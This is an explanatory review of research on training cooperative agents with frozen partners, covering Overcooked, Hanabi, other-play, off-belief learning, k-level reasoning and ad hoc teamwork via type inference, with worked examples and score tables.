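# Training agents to cooperate with fixed partners they cannot change

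## What does it mean to train with a partner that cannot change?

An artificial agent that shares a task with a partner has to fit its actions to its partner's, as when a self-driving car merges into traffic or a chatbot helps a customer change a booking. One way to train such an agent is to have it practise with a frozen partner. The partner's parameters, the stored numbers or rules that determine how it behaves, stay fixed during training, so only the agent learns. A frozen partner can be a short hand-written program, a neural network that has already been trained, a program that imitates human players, or a language model that plays the customer.

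Training takes a very large number of practice games, and Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, regard running them all with real people as unfeasible because human play is expensive to collect. A frozen stand-in can play as many games as computing time allows. Freezing the partner also turns a problem with two decision-makers into a problem with one, so ordinary single-agent methods apply. An agent trained this way may learn to accommodate people, but it may also learn the quirks of one practice partner, or a way of doing things that no stranger shares.

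### Policies, rewards and a shared kitchen

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to make a series of decisions by trial and error. In the standard description (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), an agent observes its environment, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. An episode is one complete run, such as one game, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode, often with later rewards counting for slightly less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

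With two players, each could have its own reward. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so no player gains at another's expense. In a mixed-motive game, their interests only partly overlap.

Much of the research on frozen partners uses a common-payoff game that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, adapted from the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter, and each soup they deliver earns both of them 20 points. At every step a player moves in one of four directions, stays put, or "interacts" with whatever is in front of it. Carroll and colleagues counted the points over 400 steps, in five kitchens:

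- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter route to different things, so a good pair divides the work accordingly.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, and the cooks have to avoid meeting head-on.
- Forced Coordination is laid out so that neither cook can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit has a long way round, and passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them.

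None of this is hard for one competent player controlling both cooks. It is harder for two separate players because there are usually several good ways to share the work, and both must choose the same one. For example, going round the ring works if both cooks go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but not if they go in opposite directions. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate that succeeds only if both partners follow it, such as driving on the right.

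Conventions matter even more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. It uses one of eight tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero, and a perfect game scores 25.

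Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, which is too few to spell out the colour and rank of every card that needs playing. So players read more into a hint than its literal content. If a teammate points to a single red card early on, a player can reasonably guess that the card is playable now, since the teammate would have little other reason to mention it. Experienced groups build elaborate agreements on such guesses. Researchers still use the game as a test, for instance in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) and *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025).

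The most common way to train an agent for games with two or more players is self-play, in which the agent practises with copies of itself. The copies improve as the agent does, whereas a frozen partner stays the same. Self-play is attractive in a common-payoff game because the agent and its copy can settle on any convention and both will know it, though a partner that didn't train with them won't.

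### Folding the partner into the environment

Suppose the agent and its partner are standing on either side of a gap in the kitchen that only one cook can pass through at a time. What happens next depends on both of their actions. The game's transition rule, T(s′ | s, a, b), gives the probability that situation s turns into s′ when the agent does a and the partner does b. The agent controls a but not b, which makes the problem a game.

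Now freeze the partner. Its policy ρ(b | s) gives the probability of each action b in situation s, and this probability will be the same tomorrow as today. If the partner steps into the gap seven times in ten from this position, then from the agent's side the gap is simply blocked with probability 0.7, much as if a door there tended to stick. The agent doesn't need to know that a decision lies behind it. Doing the same for every situation and every action gives a new transition rule in which b no longer appears:

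T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ρ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

We average the reward over the partner's possible actions in the same way. This leaves a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem, in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the agent's own action.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the result as an exact proposition. Solving the single-agent problem gives a best response, meaning the policy that earns the most when paired with that partner. Writing J(π, ρ) for the expected return when the agent follows π and the partner follows ρ, the best response is

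BR(ρ) = the policy π that maximises J(π, ρ)

Carroll and colleagues did this literally by placing a model of a human player inside the Overcooked environment and running an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm on the result. Yang and colleagues point out that in all but small games the algorithm finds only an approximate best response, so a trained agent can fall short of BR(ρ) even when the mathematics is exact.

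The proposition also covers partners with a memory, if that memory is counted as part of the state. Garrido-Merchán's example is tit-for-tat, a program for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that copies the other player's last move. The game against it becomes a decision problem with two states, "it will cooperate next" and "it will defect next". Suppose the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player defects alone, and each round counts 0.6 times as much as the one before. The best response is then to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 7.81, against 7.5 for cooperating throughout. If the agent can't see the partner's memory, the problem is still a single-agent one, but the agent has to infer the hidden part of the state from what the partner does.

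All this depends on the partner staying frozen. If the partner learns too, ρ changes between episodes and T′ changes with it, so the agent's problem keeps changing. The usual guarantees for single-agent methods then no longer hold. Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners violate the frozen-partner condition whenever they all train at once.

A best response is the best reply to one particular partner, and it can do poorly with a better one. Garrido-Merchán gives a common-payoff game in which each player picks one of three actions. Both players get 10 if they both pick the first, 6 if they both pick the second, and 4 if they both pick the third. Mixing the first with the second scores −20, and any other mismatch scores 0. The ideal pair therefore always picks the first action. With a partner that picks at random, however, the first action averages −3.33, the second −4.67 and the third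 1.33, so the best response is the third. An agent trained with this partner rightly learns to be cautious, but it would still pick the third action with a partner that picks the first, and they would get 0 instead of 10.

### One partner or many

Since a single partner teaches only the reply to itself, the natural step is to use several. A partner population is a set of frozen partners from which the training program draws one for each episode. The aim becomes the highest average return over the set, a formula that Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, use with every partner equally likely:

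BR(P) = the policy π that maximises the average of J(π, ρ) over partners ρ drawn from P

This seemingly small change alters the kind of problem the agent faces, because the agent isn't told which partner it has drawn. Murphy describes the general case, a decision problem with a hidden feature that stays constant within an episode but varies between episodes, and classes it among problems with a partly hidden state. In such problems, an agent can do better by remembering what it has observed.

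In a small matching game, two players each choose A or B, 20 times in a row. They get 10 points if both choose A, 8 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Half the partners in the population always play A, and the other half always play B.

| Agent's policy | With an always-A partner | With an always-B partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always B | 0 | 160 | 80 |
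| Try A, switch after a mismatch | 200 | 152 | 176 |
| Try B, switch after a mismatch | 190 | 160 | 175 |
| Told in advance which partner it has | 200 | 160 | 180 |

An agent without memory can't beat 100. It has to choose in the same way every round, and mixing A and B at random scores between 80 and 100. For such an agent, the population is equivalent to a single partner that tosses a coin each round. With memory the two differ, because one round is enough to identify which partner the agent has. Trying A first loses 8 points if the partner plays B, or 4 points on average, which is the whole gap between 176 and the 180 scored by an agent given its partner's identity at the start. Sriraman and colleagues note more generally that an agent trained for a whole population may do slightly worse with a given partner than a specialist would. They train agents whose networks carry a memory through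 the episode, and one of their test games is a twenty-round matching task.

Without the always-B partners, "always A" and "try A, switch after a mismatch" both earn 200, so nothing in training favours the more flexible policy. The agent never plays A and gets a mismatch, so training never shapes how it responds to one. If it is later paired with an always-B partner, it may keep playing A for all 20 rounds and score zero. Training with a varied set of frozen partners rewards the agent for finding out which partner it has, unlike training with a single partner like this one.

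The benefit of finding out what a partner plays also depends on how common partners who play B are. If one partner in twenty plays B, always playing A averages 190 points and switching after a mismatch averages 197.6. Switching is still better, but the gap is 7.6 points instead of 76, so a learning algorithm gets a much weaker signal.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

Papers in this field often call a training partner "fixed", which can mean three different things. The partner's parameters can be frozen, which the reduction to a single-agent problem requires. The partner can ignore the agent and act the same way whoever it is paired with. Or it can stick to one convention even if the agent would prefer another. The always-A partner has all three properties, so it is easy to miss that a partner can have some of them without the others.

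| Partner | Frozen parameters | Ignores the agent | Committed to one convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always plays A | yes | yes | yes |
| Program that tosses a coin each round | yes | yes | no |
| Program that copies the agent's last choice | yes | no | no |
| Driving program that keeps right and brakes for others | yes | no | yes |
| Learner driver who keeps right | no | no | yes |

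A frozen partner can still respond to the agent. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of flocking, where each member of the flock follows a rule that never changes, yet an agent can steer the flock because the rule depends on how the agent moves. Sriraman and colleagues go further and train partners that can follow several conventions, then freeze them. Such a partner changes its behaviour within an episode while its parameters stay fixed.

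The copying program shows why this matters for training. Suppose it opens with B and is paired with agents trained on the half-and-half population above. "Switch after a mismatch" could mean switching once and then staying put, or switching after every mismatch. With always-A and always-B partners, both policies produce identical play and score 176, so training can't distinguish them. With the copier, an agent that switches once moves to B just as the copier moves to A, so it misses a second time, then matches on B for the remaining 18 rounds and scores 144. An agent that switches after every mismatch never matches, because the copier is always one move behind it, and scores zero. Staying on A would have earned 190. The copier is frozen like the training partners, but unlike them it responds to what the agent does. Partners who can adapt in this way need their own training method.

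### Three problems, one kind of partner

Three lines of research use frozen partners, and they put different questions to them.

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of designing one agent that can cooperate with teammates it has never met, without prior coordination. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting agents to cooperate at first meeting with no further training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in a stricter sense, for the problem of finding a learning method that separate designers should agree on so that their separately trained agents will work together. Human-AI coordination is the problem of building an agent that works well with people, who make mistakes and have habits of their own.

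Researchers disagree about how distinct zero-shot coordination is from ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all teammates share one reward. Hu and colleagues stress the differences. In zero-shot coordination, an agent has no time to revise its policy once play begins, but it can assume that its partner was also trained for first meetings. Someone joining a pick-up football game can't assume this about the other players.

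Frozen partners fit ad hoc teamwork most closely. Mirsky and colleagues list "no control over teammates" among its defining assumptions, meaning that the agent may influence what its teammates do, but only in ways their existing policies allow. This assumption describes a frozen partner exactly, but it fits people less well. Carroll and colleagues saw human players learn an agent's habits during a game and begin to step out of its way, which their frozen model of a human player could not do.

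## Why do agents trained with themselves fail with others, and can arbitrary conventions be avoided?

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, which are zero-sum games, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to show why this success may not carry over to cooperation. In each game, an AI moves left or right, then a human does the same, and the AI expects the human to play perfectly.

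In the zero-sum game, the AI goes right, where it expects 3 points against a perfect opponent. The human then picks the wrong branch, and the AI gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the AI goes left, where the human's best reply would give each of them 8. The human again picks the wrong branch, and each gets 1, the worst outcome in the game. The other player's mistakes can only help the AI in the zero-sum game, but they hurt both players in the common-payoff game. An agent that trains with near-perfect copies of itself has little reason to guard against a partner's mistakes.

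Agents can fail just as badly with a partner who makes no mistakes. In a two-player zero-sum game, an optimal policy guarantees a certain score whatever the opponent does, so optimal agents from separate training runs do as well against each other as against the opponents they trained with. A common-payoff game offers no such guarantee. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each pair that trains together settles at random on left or right, so robots from different pairs crash half the time, even though each follows its own convention perfectly.

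Mixed teams of people and self-play agents have done well in some cooperative video games, such as Dota. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the AI players' individual skill, rather than good coordination, may explain those results.

### Pairing agents that trained apart

Most early AI research on Hanabi looked only at how well agents played with their own training partners, as Bard and colleagues noted in 2019. Cross-play tests the same agents with partners from other training runs. Suppose run A and run B each produce a policy for the first player and one for the second. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of the two runs as the average over both ways of mixing them:

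XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

A₁ is run A's policy for the first player, B₂ is run B's policy for the second, and J is the expected return. Researchers usually run one training program several times with different random seeds, which determine its random choices, and compare the average cross-play score with the average self-play score. A large gap means the agents depend on conventions they formed in training.

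Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents by self-play, using what was then the leading learning method for the game. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with themselves, but only 2.52 when playing with each other. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

Cross-play is also the usual test for zero-shot coordination in its strict sense, the search for a learning method that separate designers should all adopt. Hu and colleagues have in mind designers such as rival makers of self-driving cars, whose agents will meet in situations that nobody can list in advance. The designers can't agree on the policies the method produces, and they have no shared names for the game's actions, so they can't use a rule like "always pull lever 3". Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) point out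 in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that a high cross-play score is necessary for success but not sufficient, because agents from one method may still fail with agents from other methods.

### The lever game and other-play

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. They score only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9.

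Self-play always leads to one of the nine levers that pay 1, because the other pays only 0.9. But nothing distinguishes the nine, so separately trained agents pick the same one about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can single out without having met, and they get 0.9 every time if they both pick it.

Training with frozen partners doesn't necessarily help here. Treutlein and colleagues consider an agent that learns a best response to a population of self-play agents. If those partners are spread evenly over the nine levers, the agent earns 0.11 on average by pulling any of the nine and nothing by pulling the 0.9 lever, because no partner ever pulls it. More training therefore gives the agent no reason to choose the 0.9 lever, even though it would work best between two agents prepared for strangers.

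Other-play is a modified form of self-play that does find this lever. It relies on the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its situations, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever isn't. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the return when the two players' policies meet as they are. Other-play relabels the partner's policy at random:

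π* = the joint policy that maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over symmetries φ drawn from Φ

Φ is the set of all the game's symmetries, each equally likely. If the agents' policy is to pull a particular 1-point lever, the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine 1-point levers, so the average score is about 0.11. If their policy is to pull the 0.9-point lever, the partner always pulls it too, because no symmetry moves that lever, and the average score is 0.9.

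Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so there are 120 ways to permute them. Hu and colleagues give each player its own random recolouring in every training game, so one player's "red" may be the other's "blue". This prevents the agents from learning a code such as "red means discard", but they can still learn conventions based on rank, because a 1 and a 5 play different roles in the game. As in ordinary self-play, the partner isn't fixed during training.

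Other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left self-play scores almost unchanged. Training the agents to predict which of their cards were playable, without other-play, gave a slightly higher cross-play score of 17.65, and combining the two methods gave 22.07. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting the points on the table even when a team lost all its lives. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

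Recolouring doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention works equally well under all 120 colour permutations, so other-play cannot discourage it.

### Reading past moves as random

Secret codes depend on what players infer from each other's moves. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, restrict those inferences directly. An off-belief agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if a fixed policy π₀, typically one that moves at random, had chosen all the moves. When it looks ahead, it assumes that both players will follow the policy it is now learning, π₁. The value it assigns to a history h of what it has seen is

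V(h) = Σ_s P(s | h, π₀) · V_π₁(s)

where s runs over the possible full situations, including the cards the player can't see, and V_π₁(s) is the expected return from s if everyone plays π₁ from then on. A random player has no reason to prefer hinting at playable cards, so under π₀ a hint of "red" is no evidence that the card is playable. The rules still guarantee that the card is red. Hu and colleagues call this kind of information grounded.

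They demonstrate the method in a game with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can quit and gain 1 point, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the pet, or switch a light on or leave it off, which doesn't affect the score. Bob then either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or quits and gains 0.5. The two share the total score.

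Self-play agents learn to signal with the light. About half learn that "on" means cat and half that it means dog, so in cross-play they score either 10 or −10. A Bob trained with off-belief learning treats the light as random, so guessing would earn him zero on average, and he quits for 0.5 instead. Alice therefore gets 0.5 if she uses the light, 1 if she quits, and 5 if she removes the wall (10 for Bob's correct guess minus 5 for the removal). She removes the wall, and agents from any two runs score 5 together.

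Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has exactly one solution for a given π₀ and a given strength of preference for better actions. Separately trained agents should therefore end up with the same policy, without anyone having to list the game's symmetries. The proof covers games in which players take turns. If both players pull a lever at the same time in a single round, there are no past moves to reinterpret, so the method is identical to self-play. Designers can avoid this by treating one player as moving first, but the order they choose can change the resulting policy. The method also needs a simulator that can restart the game from imagined situations.

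In Hanabi, off-belief agents that rely only on grounded information average 20.92 points with themselves and 20.85 in cross-play, which shows how well a team can play without conventions. Using this policy as the new π₀ and training again adds one layer of inference, so the level-2 agent interprets a hint as coming from a player who is trying to be useful. After four levels, the average is 24.10 with themselves and 23.76 in cross-play.

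### Training each level on the one below

Off-belief learning uses a frozen policy only to interpret past actions, whereas k-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural game theory, trains each new policy with a frozen one as its partner. Level 0 plays at random, level 1 is a best response to level 0, level 2 is a best response to level 1, and so on. Separate designers can all start from the same random player, so in principle they should arrive at the same policy at each level.

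The cat-and-dog game shows a weakness of this approach. A level-1 Alice has trained with a Bob who picks at random among his three options even after seeing the pet. Removing the wall would earn her an average of (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 − 5 = −4.83, so she quits for 1 point. The higher-level agents that Hu and colleagues trained immediately adopted arbitrary light codes and never learned to remove the wall.

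The 2020 paper on other-play also tried k-level reasoning in Hanabi, but none of its five levels averaged more than 2.5 points in cross-play. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) scored much higher and traced part of the difficulty to freezing each level before training the next. They first trained the levels this way, for 24 hours each, and each level fitted itself to the quirks of the frozen agent below. The level-5 agents averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agents they had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They lost all their lives in 0.4% of games with the familiar partners and about 20% with the unfamiliar ones.

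Cui and colleagues then trained all the levels at once, for 24 hours in total, with each level practising on regularly updated copies of the one below. Level 5 averaged 23.47 with familiar level-4 partners and 23.16 with unfamiliar ones. The method seems to work because the partners are still learning rather than frozen. Policies early in training are close to random, so these partners take the agent into more varied situations and give it fewer dependable signals to exploit, and it has to rely more on grounded information.

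Their final method, SyKLRBR (synchronous k-level reasoning with a best response), adds an agent that trains with all the levels, mostly the top two. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column gives scores with a human proxy, which Cui and colleagues trained to imitate players in about 209,000 online games.

| Training method | With itself | Cross-play | With human proxy |
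|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| K-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level, all levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| SyKLRBR | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

The self-play agents had a different network design, so their row is only roughly comparable. Cui and colleagues report that SyKLRBR set a new record with the human proxy, but they list level-4 off-belief learning at 16.00. The off-belief learning paper reports 16.76, which would put that method slightly ahead of SyKLRBR.

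Cross-play scores do not reliably predict scores with the human proxy. Other-play beats one-level-at-a-time training by more than four points in cross-play but scores more than four points lower with the proxy. Other-play agents in Hanabi consistently settle on conventions about rank. The agents share these conventions with each other, but a partner with different habits can't follow them.

### Unknown symmetries and leftover ties

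Other-play also needs someone to supply the game's symmetries, which is easy for the colours in Hanabi but much harder for a messy real task. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) learn the symmetries instead. They train several agents by self-play, freeze them, and search for relabellings under which the frozen agents still score well together. Such a relabelling only has to turn one good way of playing into another that is equally good, even if it doesn't preserve the rules of the game.

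In Hanabi, their self-play agents averaged 4.02 in cross-play. Other-play raised this to 8.61 with all 120 colour permutations and to 21.64 with 11 learned relabellings. That difference is less striking given that the original other-play agents scored 22.07 with colour permutations and a different learning algorithm. Muglich and colleagues also tried a kitchen from Overcooked V2, a harder version of the cooking game in which players have different information. Cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28, so the gap between them narrowed mostly because the agents did worse with their own partners.

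A simpler remedy is to give the agent an unusually large bonus for varying its actions during training, then remove the randomness afterwards. In *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) find that this can greatly improve cross-play without requiring a list of the game's symmetries, but they also give examples of games where it fails to find the best policy that respects the symmetries. If a game has no symmetries left to exploit, agents need another shared reference point, and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes using what both agents are attending to.

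Even with a complete list of symmetries, other-play can leave strategies tied. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game in which two players each pull one of two levers. A match earns 1 point, a mismatch loses 1, and each player sees what the other pulled after the first round. Neither lever stands out, so other-play agents start by choosing at random. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. If they mismatch, they choose at random again. Both rules average 0.5 points per game when the two agents follow the same one, so the other-play objective doesn't favor either. But when an agent that repeats is paired with one that switches, a match in the first round always leads to a mismatch in the second, and the average falls to −0.5.

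Muglich and colleagues observe that the tie disappears with three levers. After a match, the only lever that stands out is the one both players just pulled, and after a mismatch it is the one neither pulled. Muglich and colleagues' learned relabellings don't resolve the two-lever version.

### What should zero-shot coordination mean?

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best possible method for designers who share no labels. Treutlein and colleagues point out that this argument requires a single best policy, which the two-lever game doesn't have. They add a tie-breaker, in which each designer trains many other-play policies, scores them with an agreed function, and keeps the highest-scoring one. In their experiments, the function was a neural network with random parameters generated from a seed that all the designers shared.

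They prove that a version of this method is optimal for the problem as stated. But the agreed function is another arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. They conclude that the definition is at fault. Their revised definition lets designers share high-level ideas for a method but no code, parameters or seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

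Wolski and colleagues have since tested whether such details matter much. They wrote 22 variants of other-play for the cooperative card game Yokai, with different networks and training settings, and discarded the 11 that played poorly. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 points between agents from the same variant and 4.85 between agents from different variants. This suggests the details matter little for other-play, though the test covered only one game and one base algorithm, and a single team wrote all the variants.

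Other researchers have loosened the definition. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that recent work counts partners trained by other methods, and even people, as zero-shot partners. This brings the problem close to ad hoc teamwork. It also weakens the case for other-play and off-belief learning, whose guarantees depend on the partner having been trained the same way.

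Language models complicate this because they can use the meanings of words as well as a game's structure. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had models play the cat-and-dog game from a written description. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read it as "dog", and each described its own choice as the usual or natural one. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of trials, but in only about 5% when told that its partner was an identical copy. When all the models received the same short text of general coordination principles, they consistently took the safe 5 points.

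Newer models do much better when they can write and revise a program. Chirra and colleagues asked coding agents, which are language models with tools for running code, to write policies that would work with independently written partners. The agents could get practice scores only from self-play. In one Overcooked V2 kitchen where partners have to form a convention during the game, programs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 231 with their own partners and 218 with programs from other runs. The corresponding scores for other-play were 175 and −11. Programs from different companies' models also worked together. Evidently, an agent that relies on self-play scores can still avoid arbitrary conventions if something else guides its choice. In this case, the guide may have been the instruction to work with independently written partners, or a sense of what is reasonable that the models absorbed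 from human writing.

Avoiding arbitrary conventions may not be the right goal with people, who often agree on conventions before they start. Chirra and colleagues mention footballers deciding who will go in goal, and Hanabi players who adopt a published set of conventions. When they gave coding agents a description of some of these Hanabi conventions, the resulting programs played better with a bot that follows the conventions than earlier zero-shot methods did. They still fell short of the strongest methods in self-play and cross-play.

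Sriraman and colleagues object to other-play on similar grounds. They argue that people don't always choose an option even when it stands out, and may instead follow habits from their circumstances and earlier partners. They therefore train agents to work with any convention found among the agents' training partners.

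## How does an agent work out what kind of teammate it has?

An agent that can follow several conventions still has to find out which one its partner follows. This is central to ad hoc teamwork, which *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) set as a challenge for AI researchers. In the paper's first example, a cyclist has a bad fall in a park in a foreign country, and several strangers rush to help. Someone should call an ambulance and someone should check that the victim is breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or who knows first aid, and the helpers don't all speak the same language.

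Stone and colleagues proposed a way to compare two agents as ad hoc teammates. An evaluator picks a task and a team that can already do it to a minimum standard, removes one member at random, and records the team's score with each candidate in that member's place. After many repetitions, the candidate with the higher total is the better teammate, though only for that range of tasks and teammates.

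Mirsky and colleagues define the problem with two assumptions besides the agent's lack of control over its teammates. First, the agent has had no chance to agree on roles or train with its current teammates. Second, everyone shares an objective, although a teammate may also have compatible goals of its own, like a striker who earns a bonus for each goal. The agent may still know something about teammates in general, from earlier games or from an expert, and most methods rely heavily on this knowledge.

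### Updating beliefs about types

A common approach is to give the agent a library of types. Each type is a policy a teammate might follow, and the agent learns a best response to each one in advance. When it meets a new teammate, it only has to work out which type the teammate is.

Suppose a new cook in the Overcooked kitchen is either an onion-fetcher, who heads for the onions on 80% of trips, or a dish-fetcher, who does so on 30%. The agent starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule after each trip:

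P(θ | h, a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ | h) / Σ_θ′ P(a | θ′) · P(θ′ | h)

Here θ is a type, h is what the agent has seen so far, and a is the action it has just seen. One trip to the onions raises the agent's belief that its partner is an onion-fetcher from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%. A second trip raises it to 88% and a third to 95%, because each trip multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. The agent can then play its best response to an onion-fetcher, which is probably to look after the dishes. Or it can average each action's expected return over the possible types, weighted by its beliefs, and pick the action with the highest average, which is safer while it is still unsure.

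Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's HBA method (2013) is a well-known version of this approach. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes HBA as treating ad hoc teamwork as a Bayesian game, in which players are uncertain about each other's types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tried HBA with people, using types that experts had designed.

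*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) later analysed when the resulting beliefs will be correct. Its correctness results assume that the library contains every type that teammates actually have. The standard formula also treats the types of different teammates as independent. If two teammates always come as a matched pair, an agent using this formula would ignore what one of them reveals about the other.

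How much the agent learns can also depend on its own actions. *An Analysis Framework for Ad Hoc Teamwork Tasks* (Barrett and Stone, 2012) describes a matching game with two actions, where the teammate either always plays the first action or copies the agent's previous choice. As long as the agent plays the first action, both types behave the same way, so it learns nothing about which one it has. To tell them apart, it has to play the second action and accept a mismatch. If matching on the second action earns 1 point and matching on the first earns 0.5, the test can be well worth it, because a copier will follow the agent to the better action.

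### Recognising football teams

*Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) applies the idea to RoboCup's simulated football league with an algorithm called PLASTIC-Policy. The agent first plays practice games with each of several past teams, storing what it sees and learning a separate policy for each team. When it joins a new team, it finds the most similar stored situation for each past team and compares what followed with what has just happened in the current game. It then uses the policy for the past team that currently seems the closest match.

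Plain Bayesian updating is risky here, because a single wrong prediction can reduce a type's probability to zero, and no later evidence can revive it. Barrett and Stone therefore use a gentler rule that multiplies each type's weight by

1 − 0.1 × (1 − probability the type gave to what happened)

and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A type that considered an event impossible loses only a tenth of its weight before rescaling. The price is slower learning. Three trips to the onions would move the agent in the kitchen example from 50% to only 54%, and it would need 57 trips to reach 95%.

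The test was half-field offence, in which attackers have 50 seconds to score before the defence wins the ball or the ball leaves the defenders' half. Either two attackers played two defenders or four played five, counting the goalkeeper as a defender. The teammates came from seven existing teams, including six of the top eight from the 2013 competition. Their programmers had built them to play with their own side, not with an unfamiliar teammate.

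In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues present this work alongside a version of PLASTIC that models past teammates and plans its moves during play. They tested the planning version with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game, where predators on a grid have to surround their prey. In both games, they report, PLASTIC adapted quickly by using similarities between new and past teammates, although they had done nothing to ensure that such similarities existed. However, two of the seven football teams came from the same developers: one was Helios, and the other was basic code that the Helios developers had released.

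### A teammate who isn't in the library

Suppose the new cook is neither an onion-fetcher nor a dish-fetcher and heads for the onions on 60% of trips. After 50 trips, 30 of them to the onions, Bayes' rule gives the onion-fetcher type a probability of almost 99%, because its rate of 80% fits those trips better than the dish-fetcher's 30%. These probabilities only compare the types in the library with each other, so the agent can become nearly certain of a type that describes its teammate poorly. If this cook fetches onions but leaves them on the counter, an agent that only looks after the dishes will produce no soup.

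A larger library makes such gaps less likely, and later methods generate the types automatically instead of relying on experts. But grouping many teammates under one type creates another problem, which Xing and colleagues call type confounding. In their example, the owner of a pet-boarding shop tries two ways of caring for cats. The first pleases 600 of 1,000 customers and the second 500 of 1,000, so the first looks like the best response to cats. Yet when kittens and adult cats are counted separately, the second does better with both.

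The following made-up figures show how this can happen:

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Adult cats | 560 of 800 (70%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Kittens | 40 of 200 (20%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |
| All cats | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The owner happened to use the first method mostly on adult cats, which are easier to please. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Xing and colleagues correct for it by estimating each policy's success with each kind of teammate, then weighting the results by how common that kind is within the type:

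success of policy π with type θ = Σ_n P(success | π, n) · P(n | θ)

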